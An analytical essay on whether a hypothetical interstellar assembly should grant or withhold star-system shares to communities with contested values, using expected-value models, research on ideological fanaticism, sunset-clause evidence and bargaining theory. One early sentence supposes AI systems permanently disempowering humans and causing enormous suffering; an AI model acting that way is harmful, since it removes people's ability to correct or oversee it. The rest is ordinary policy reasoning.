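Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, writes for people who care most about preventing bad outcomes. Others had argued that even a small credence in the opposite view, perhaps 1 to 20 percent, justifies putting survival first and leaving the moral question to our descendants. Gloor replies that a future controlled by thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds would already avoid most of the bad outcomes. Leaving the question to them therefore acts on the concern about suffering only in the case where it matters least. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, so that compassionate people never gain control.

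DiGiovanni worries more that people will lack the power to correct the mistake than that they will lack the motive. If people settle space before they have reflected together, their civilizations could end up too far apart to coordinate on any moral aim. AI systems might also permanently disempower humans and then cause enormous suffering. In both cases, well-meaning people might survive but be unable to correct the mistake.

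*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post that collects these passages, asks why a world would be so terrible if its inhabitants were able and willing to reflect and to agree on ending it. The post recommends putting some effort into preventing the worst futures now, without relying on later people to do it, but it doesn't recommend extinction.

Several readers of the post qualified its argument. One said that an option can also have "disvalue", since people who keep their options open may lose control of them. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, likewise describes the option value of survival as neither clearly positive nor large. Another reader thought the argument works best when the person who keeps an option open also makes the later choice, because humanity as a whole may choose the opposite of what that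 person would want. A third complained that the post's title was too broad, because the objection concerns extinction, not option value in general.

Gloor concedes that some option value remains. Even wise successors would have some risks of suffering left to reduce after long reflection. They might also learn that different risks matter, for example that the greater danger is failing to prevent suffering that would occur without them. And if many people come to care most about creating good lives, that may suggest that the future holds more value by their standard than it now appears to. Gloor thinks option value is highly relevant for someone with a reasonably large credence in such views, but not for someone with a very small one.

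The objection is most convincing if a future's quality depends almost entirely on how good the people in charge are. That is plausible at the extremes, but many futures may lie between them. The assembly's ancestors practised slavery and their descendants ended it, so a society can do great wrong and still correct itself.

### One share among many

In the debate about survival, the people who make a future terrible are also the ones who would have to correct it. Admitting a community to a share separates these two groups. If the second community turns out to be monstrous, it holds ten of the thousand star systems, and the owners of the other 990 can still act. The objection applies in its original form only if admission also changes who controls the assembly, as it might if newcomers receive votes.

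The objection fits exclusion better because the excluded community has no power of its own, so only the people who wrongly excluded it, or their successors, can correct the mistake.

Still, outsiders who could recall a share may choose not to. Gloor imagines a future that grants every person, including a few sadists, an astronomical quantity of resources to use as they like. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and colleagues, gives several reasons why the others might leave the sadists alone, even if most of them are kind. They may regard intervention as a kind of colonialism, or fear being called bigots. They may value other communities' autonomy more than they care about distant strangers, and they may doubt that digital victims can suffer at all. The harder recall is, the more they have to care before they will attempt it, and technologies that favour defence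 would make it harder.

Althaus and colleagues point out that no internal protest overthrew Stalin, Mao, the Nazis or the Khmer Rouge, and that foreign armies defeated the last two. But the invaders acted largely for their own security. The United States entered the Second World War after Japan attacked it, and Vietnam invaded Cambodia after the Khmer Rouge had repeatedly raided its border. The first community would let its own children die but might never threaten anyone else, in which case its neighbours would have no such reason to act.

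Horror can also motivate people to act. If outsiders tolerate minor wrongs but intervene against atrocities, recall will be most likely where it matters most. The objection regains its force if the worst value systems are the hardest to recall.

### Fanatics as owners

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three traits: certainty about both facts and morals, hatred that divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and readiness to use any means, including violence. People have these traits to different degrees, and the most dangerous fanatics have all three. A Nazi who lacked certainty might still change his mind, and someone who hates but will not use violence does little damage. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King, who held radical views for his time but listened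 to evidence, built coalitions and rejected violence. By the same standard, the assembly's first community is not fanatical merely because it believes in hardship. To judge whether it is, the assembly would have to know whether the community's members tolerate doubt and how they regard people who live comfortably.

Each trait makes recall harder. Owners of a share who are certain of their beliefs are unlikely to reform by themselves. Most people have some reason to change course when they learn that they are wrong, but fanatics treat doubt itself as evil and often want confirmation more than truth. Some try to change the world to fit their beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

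Better conditions for reflection might not help. Some philosophers suggest we should respect what people *would* want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. But a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to argument. Althaus and colleagues allow that someone might design a neutral process of reflection and persuade some fanatics to enter it by arguing that more knowledge can only vindicate a person who is right. They also think many fanatics are capable of reform.

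Hatred of outsiders makes it harder to get the share back through trade. *Moral trade* is an exchange between parties with different values that leaves each better off by its own values. For example, people who care only about happiness and people who care only about wisdom might build one society that is both happy and wise. No such arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, because Nazi ideology required the elimination of the Jews. Fanatics also tend to have sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything, so an offer of compensation may only insult them. If they do agree to a deal, others have reason to doubt their promises more than their threats, since the promises are made to people they consider evil.

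People willing to use any means will prepare for a fight. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its national income on its military and nuclear programme while many of its people are malnourished. Its economy is tiny, but it can threaten enough damage to deter far richer countries from intervening.

Fanaticism also has weaknesses that make recall easier. Fanatics quarrel with each other, drive away talented people and reject useful knowledge. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime despised "Jewish physics", and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor united a reluctant America against Japan. But these weaknesses matter most when fanatics have to compete. A community that can defend its ten systems without inventing anything new or winning allies might survive despite these weaknesses.

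### How many people would create a hell?

A value system can be much worse than one that neglects its children. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about punishing evil people with extreme suffering forever. They analysed the answers of 1,084 who passed attention checks, reported answering honestly and met other criteria. One of their questions was whether we should create hell if it did not exist.

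Because people often answer such questions carelessly, the researchers counted only respondents who agreed and also said elsewhere that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain "forever" and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two similar questions, about wanting a system of eternal punishment and being willing to create one, gave roughly similar results. People who wanted to create hell were also somewhat more likely to agree with statements typical of fanaticism, with correlations of about 0.26 to 0.37.

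Althaus and colleagues warn that answers to abstract hypotheticals are unreliable and may not reflect what people would do. The samples came from online panels that do not represent whole countries, translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, and paid respondents may have clicked through quickly. Pakistan's data were the weakest. Only 13 percent of its sample met the criteria, and of those, 51 percent wanted to create hell but only 10.5 percent answered all three questions consistently. A stricter sample of 748 people from all six countries gave similar but somewhat less punitive results. Wei Dai added that the Chinese participants seem to have answered less carefully than the American and British ones, so their answers may be noisier even after filtering. The differences between countries are therefore not very reliable.

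The survey is better evidence that such wishes exist in many societies than of how many people hold them. The assembly can't use it to estimate how many communities would organise themselves around eternal punishment, but it makes it harder to assume that nobody would use a share of the future this way.

### When the worst cases are the hardest to recall

The model of the two votes used one figure for the harm from a wrongful admission and one for the chance of recall. Real harms are probably very uneven. Althaus and colleagues count 116 mass killings since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each, and the ten worst account for 68 percent of the deaths. They consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of those ten, though they acknowledge some of their classifications are debatable.

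Suppose, then, that an unacceptable second community could be either mildly or severely bad. The averages are the same as before, a cost of 40 and a recall chance of 0.9, but the severe case is much harder to recall:

| Case | Probability | Cost if the share stays | Chance of recall | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.4 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 160 | 0.54 | 7.36 |

Admission still has an expected gain of 5 from the chance that the community is acceptable. But the expected loss is now 7.4 instead of 2, so admission is worth −2.4 instead of 3. Exclusion is still worth 0.5, so the assembly should now refuse.

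The difference comes from the covariance of r and b, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. If the community is unacceptable, the average loss that remains after any recall is

(1 − average r) × average b − covariance of r and b

The covariance here is −10.8, so the average remaining loss is 4 + 10.8 = 14.8. The community has an even chance of being unacceptable, so the expected loss is half of that, 7.4. An assembly that multiplied the two averages would miss nearly three quarters of the expected loss. *Which World Gets Saved* raises a similar difficulty about preventing extinction, since the value of saving the world depends on which worlds get saved.

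If outsiders respond to horror, admission is worth more than in the original model. With the same averages but a 99 percent chance of recall in the severe case, it would be worth 4.35. Admission remains the better vote if that chance is above about 73 percent, so the assembly should estimate it directly.

Recognising severe cases before the vote would help even more. If the assembly could identify and refuse all of them, and admitted the community otherwise, its policy would be worth 4.96. No real test would be so reliable, because a community can conceal its aims or acquire new ones. Less than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust.

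### Judges who will not reopen the case

A test for fanaticism also gives power to whoever applies it, and they may find fanaticism in anyone they dislike. Critics called Martin Luther King Jr. an extremist, a charge he answered in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail. If the assembly excludes a community out of prejudice, the same prejudice will make it unwilling to reconsider.

This lowers s in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose that 80 percent of assemblies are fair-minded. They wrongly refuse one acceptable community in ten and later correct nine tenths of these mistakes. The other 20 percent are prejudiced, and so are their successors. They refuse nine acceptable communities in ten and correct only a tenth of these mistakes. Averaged over all assemblies, the chance of correction is 74 percent. But prejudiced assemblies commit about 69 percent of the wrongful exclusions, so the chance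 that a wrongful exclusion is corrected is about 35 percent.

For the second community, this reduces the value of exclusion from 3.7 to about 1.7. If admission is worth 3, as it was before the severe case was separated from the mild one, admission becomes the better vote. But prejudiced successors might also take back a share that the community deserved to keep. If the chance of that is above about 25 percent, exclusion is better again.

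An assembly can't easily tell whether it is prejudiced, because prejudiced members may feel just as sure of their fairness as anyone else. Judges who aren't fanatics may also resist reopening a case. Althaus and colleagues note that psychologically healthy people find it painful to admit mistakes even about trivial matters, and cite research in which around 20 percent of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. In their own survey, more than half of respondents thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. People with such views could belong to the assembly as well as to the communities it judges.

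If the assembly allows for both severe cases and prejudiced judges, admission is worth −2.4 and exclusion about 1.7, so it should refuse the second community. This conclusion depends on valuing an acceptable community at only 10 and a severe mistake at −160. If some of the communities that prejudice keeps out would have contributed far more than 10, wrongful exclusion could do as much harm as a severe mistake, and the assembly would have to estimate how likely its successors are to correct those exclusions in particular.

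## Can the decision be arranged so that it stays reversible?

The chance of recall, r, and the chance of late admission, s, depend partly on how the assembly designs its decision. It can write an end date into a grant, for example, or leave some star systems unclaimed for communities it may have misjudged. These arrangements have drawbacks, so the assembly needs to know what a higher r or s would be worth.

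### The value of raising r or s

The second community's value system has an even chance of being acceptable. A lasting share is worth 10 if the system is acceptable and −40 if it isn't, and the assembly learns which is true after either vote. If recall and late admission would each succeed half the time, exclusion is worth 2.5 and admission −5, so the assembly should exclude the community.

Raising s to 0.9 makes exclusion worth 4.5, a gain of 2. Raising r to 0.9 instead makes admission worth 3, only 0.5 more than the assembly could already get by excluding. The gain is small because admission isn't worth more than exclusion until r passes 0.875. If the assembly has already raised s to 0.9, raising r to 0.9 as well gains nothing, because exclusion is still worth more.

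Other numbers reverse this ranking. The table keeps the same stakes but varies the chance that the community is acceptable:

| Chance of being acceptable | Best vote at r = s = 0.5 | Best vote with s raised to 0.9 | Best vote with r raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | exclude (2.5) | exclude (4.5) | admit (3) |
| 80% | either (4) | exclude (7.2) | admit (7.2) |
| 90% | admit (7) | exclude (8.1) | admit (8.6) |

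If r and s start out equal and the assembly can raise either by the same amount, it should raise r whenever pa is greater than (1 − p)b. In that case it would admit the community even if both votes were final. With these stakes, the community's chance of being acceptable has to be above 80 percent.

The gains also depend on where r and s start. If r is 0.85 and s is 0.5, excluding the second community is still slightly better, but raising r by 0.1 gains 1.5, while raising s by 0.1 gains only 0.5. Once admission is the better vote, each percentage point of r adds 0.2, four times what a point of s adds under exclusion.

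### Leaving star systems unclaimed

A reserve of unclaimed systems guards against wrongful exclusion in the same way as withholding, but it can be much smaller than the total of the refused claims. Suppose the assembly refuses twenty communities that each asked for ten systems, and each refusal has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Setting aside ten systems for each community would take 200. A common reserve of 40 would correct every mistake about 96 percent of the time, provided the mistakes are independent. If one prejudice caused all twenty refusals, they may all be wrong, and the reserve would then satisfy only four communities.

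Later assemblies may also be tempted to spend the reserve, and as with the repeated votes described earlier, even a small chance in each century adds up. Other communities might take it. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* describes a related danger called the "unilateralist's curse." When any member of a group can take an irreversible step alone, the chance that someone does grows with the size of the group. If 100 communities each have an independent 1 percent chance of seizing the reserve, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

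Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the real future of space. Its author thinks the default is reasonably likely to be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab resources holds them indefinitely. To keep options open, governments could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them. These rules could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. A new law or treaty could also require international agreement for any claim outside the solar system. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there.

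A trigger makes such rules easier to accept, since nobody gives up anything at first. But Forethought expects that large-scale settlement may begin only a few years after people realise it is coming. A ban would then have to hold just when breaking it had become most profitable. Even a successful ban would leave the resources unused while it lasted.

A government could instead collect distant resources and bring them home. The online post *Governments might prefer bringing resources back* argues that no government in the solar system could effectively rule colonies beyond the closest few stars, so a government might prefer not to found any. The assembly could pay the community an income from these resources and stop paying if the community proved unacceptable. This arrangement would be easy to reverse, but the community would have no world of its own and would depend on the kind of revocable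 payments that poor families in Acemoglu and Robinson's model had good reason to distrust.

### Records of excluded value systems

Admitting a value system later also requires that someone still holds it. The assembly could guard against its disappearance by keeping a record of it, much as seed banks keep seeds of crops that farmers no longer grow. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway stores duplicates of seeds from collections around the world. In 2015, researchers who had lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew some of their duplicates. They grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco and later returned fresh seeds to the vault.

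An archive preserves only part of a value system because the system includes its followers, and a record doesn't grow into followers the way a seed grows into a plant. The record may also be biased against the creed it describes. Most of what historians know about the Cathars comes from inquisitors and other opponents. The assembly could reduce both problems by letting the community write its own account and by supporting a small number of people who still live by its beliefs.

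An archive can't replace a reserve, because people who revive the creed will still need somewhere to live. An archive may also help someone revive a value system that the assembly was right to refuse.

### Small and staged shares

The assembly could guard against wrongful admission by giving the second community one system and adding the other nine if it proves acceptable. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* likewise recommends putting more effort into research and small-scale tests when a step is hard to reverse.

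Suppose each system is worth 1 if the community is acceptable and −4 if it is not. Recall works 95 percent of the time for a single system but only half the time for all ten. If the community proves acceptable, a later assembly has an even chance of granting the other nine. Granting one system first is then worth 2.65, compared with −5 for granting all ten at once. If a refusal would also reveal whether the community is acceptable, exclusion with s at 0.5 is worth 2.5, so starting with one system adds little. If only admission reveals this, exclusion is worth 0 and starting with one system is clearly the best choice.

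Staging can fail because a community may hide its aims while it is on trial, and even one system could let it claim many others. A later assembly might also keep inventing new tests for a community that has passed every earlier one, which would exclude it from the remaining nine systems.

### End dates, conditions and inspection

A time-limited grant makes a wrongful admission easier to end because the grant expires if the assembly can't agree to renew it. In the earlier assembly of 110 members, recall needs 74 votes. If renewal needs 74 votes, 37 opponents are enough to end the grant. But 37 opponents could also expel a community that deserved to stay, so a time limit raises both r and w, the chance of a wrongful recall. And a community that has armed itself may ignore the end date.

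Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless lawmakers reauthorise them. The period could also depend on how much computation has taken place, because a community of fast digital minds might live through many generations in 20 calendar years.

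The assembly could also attach conditions to a share, such as a ban on heavy weapons and a right for anyone to leave, and send inspectors to check compliance. Inspection guards against wrongful admission by exposing abuses while the community is still weak. It works badly over interstellar distances, and it can't expose aims that the community hasn't yet acted on.

Some conditions would defeat the purpose of the share, such as the medical-care requirement, which would effectively exclude the first community. A right to leave at adulthood would interfere less but would protect only the children who survived that long.

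### Real review or routine renewal?

Scheduled reviews could correct both errors, if later assemblies take them seriously. Legislatures have tried something similar with *sunset clauses*, which end a law or public body on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, describe many reviews that were brief or poorly informed. Only 13 members of Britain's House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005. A committee spent 32 minutes considering whether to extend another anti-terrorism law for five years. In the United States, 16 sections of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress reauthorised the act several times after very limited evaluation.

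Emergency laws may be an unusually hard test, because few politicians want to look weak on terrorism. Texas has reviewed its ordinary state agencies since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, 603 reviews have led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programs outright and another 54 whose functions were merged or moved elsewhere. Since 2001, the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations. These are the commission's own figures, and it presents them as a success. They suggest that serious review is possible but that the agencies and programs reviewed are seldom abolished as a result. Many of them can't be abolished this way, including nine of the 12 in the commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025).

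Reviews may also become less effective with repetition. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that early reviews in American states probably removed the least useful agencies, and that the others then learned how to survive them. Molloy and colleagues cite a 1990 survey that found 12 states had given up sunset reviews, partly because of the cost, the lobbying and disappointment that so few agencies closed. Communities that hold shares could also learn to pass reviews.

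Expiry is more common than this record suggests. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary laws studied in Israel's parliament expired, but also challenges the belief that lawmakers use such laws to experiment and improve regulation. Kysar (2011) similarly argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information. A share can therefore expire without anyone having learned whether the community deserved it.

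The prospect of a review may even make the original decision worse. Members who would never accept a permanent share might approve a temporary one with little scrutiny because they expect their successors to examine it properly. Partly for this reason, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit argue in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* that lawmakers should not make a law temporary merely to overcome opposition.

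Molloy and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what a review will examine, who will conduct it, and when enough evidence will be available. The assembly could ask an independent reviewer to report on specific questions, such as whether people can leave the community. It should not rely on the number of reviews, because the same habits or prejudices may determine the outcome of every one.

### Why revocable shares buy less cooperation

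The main objection to these arrangements is that groups are less likely to strike a bargain over shares the assembly can take back. Communities with different values could gain a great deal from moral trade. For example, Forethought imagines one group using the Milky Way for a society that most people would consider a utopia, while another uses all the other galaxies to create as much wellbeing as possible, so that each gets almost everything it wants. But nobody can recall the second group's share once it has left for those galaxies, and if the group expected a recall, it might not agree to leave the Milky Way to the first.

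Some moral trades don't need a binding promise. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives an example in which Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if Paul, who already gives to the poor, stops eating meat. Either can end the deal at any time. If Paul goes back to eating meat, Victoria can stop donating, so neither has much to lose by trusting the other. The assembly's bargains may be less balanced. If the community gives up its weapons in exchange for ten systems and the assembly later takes the systems back, the community can't simply return to where it started.

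This is the same commitment problem that makes it hard for the assembly to buy back a share. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one betrayed may not live to retaliate.

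Fearon shows when an advantage from attacking first rules out a stable peace. Let f be the assembly's chance of winning a war over the disputed systems if it attacks first, and d its chance if the community attacks first. Let c₁ and c₂ be what war would cost each side, as fractions of the value of the systems. If neither side is risk-averse, a peaceful division can hold without outside enforcement only if

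f − d < c₁ + c₂

Suppose f is 0.8 and d is 0.4. If each side's losses from war would be 0.15, at least one side will prefer to attack under any division. If they would be 0.25, peace can hold only if the assembly gets between 55 and 65 percent of the disputed systems.

Fearon doubts that leaders often face the extreme case, and thinks first-strike advantages more often contribute to war by leaving fewer acceptable deals. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power, including the problems that arise when parties bargain over something that will affect their future strength. Star systems are a clear example. A community that expects a hostile review in 20 years has a reason to arm before then, and an assembly that sees it arming has a reason to recall the share early. Smaller stages could help by shifting less power at a time.

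The community may also hide settlements from inspectors or use up its resources before anyone can take them. Suppose it can gain 60 by exhausting an asteroid belt now, or 100 by preserving it until after the next renewal. It will preserve the belt only if it thinks renewal is more than 60 percent likely.

Economists study a related problem called *hold-up*, in which one party has to invest first and the other can then demand better terms. Suppose that building a city costs the community 6 and would bring it 10. Once the city is built, a later assembly could threaten recall unless the community handed over half of its benefit. The community would be left with 5, less than it spent, so it won't build if it foresees the threat. Such threats are plausible, since the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* describes legislatures using sunset review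 to keep agencies in line. Hold-up would also make the assembly's experiment less informative, because a community afraid to build reveals little about the society it would create if its share were secure.

### Can recall be limited to the right cases?

Temporary terms don't always discourage cooperation. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and the members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But none of these countries risked losing its home if the negotiations went badly.

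An acceptable community has more to fear from w than from r. Most replies to the objection therefore propose ways to prevent wrongful recalls without making justified ones harder. The assembly could promise to revoke a share only on narrow grounds, such as attacking a neighbour or preventing people from leaving. The community could then build without worrying that it would lose its share if its neighbours' tastes changed.

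Narrow grounds also rule out recall for wrongs that nobody foresaw. Suppose broad grounds give r = 0.9 and w = 0.3, and narrow grounds give r = 0.7 and w = 0.05. Admitting the second community is then worth 1.5 on broad grounds and −1.25 on narrow ones. With these stakes, narrow grounds are better than broad ones only if they lower w by more than four times as much as they lower r, or if the extra cooperation they bring makes up the difference.

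Neutral judges could decide whether the community had broken the terms. They should not come from communities that would receive its systems, and both sides could help choose them. Without ships to enforce their rulings, the judges could be ignored, but a court with enough ships to overrule everyone would itself hold enormous power. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a hypothetical example of this danger, in which a strong world government removes a 1 percent risk of extinction but makes the future 5 percent less valuable by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control.

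The assembly could be allowed to revoke a share if it paid compensation. Ord points out that contract law usually works this way: a court doesn't force an actor to make a film, but the actor may have to pay for breaking the contract. Suppose a greedy majority would gain 10 by taking the second community's systems, while leaving them with an unacceptable community would do 40 in harm. Compensation set between 10 and 40 would make a greedy recall unprofitable and leave a justified one worthwhile. But it would also protect communities that did only moderate harm, and it wouldn't stop an assembly that wrongly believed it was preventing an atrocity.

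Ord suggests that parties to a moral trade put money in escrow, with a third party holding it until they have kept their promises. The assembly could make a promise of payment credible in the same way, by depositing some star systems with other communities. But a community with sacred values may refuse any payment, and a dangerous one could use the payment to start again elsewhere.

Making every promise unbreakable would create a different danger, because the same methods could make threats credible. Forethought warns that people might threaten to create things others consider terrible, such as animal suffering, to extort resources from them. The assembly could instead bind its successors only to the terms of recall, including the grounds, the judges and the compensation, and leave the share itself revocable. Those terms would need reliable enforcement, perhaps by AI systems like those described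 earlier for treaties. A later assembly that discovered an unforeseen wrong could not then widen the grounds for recall, even if everyone outside the community agreed that it should.
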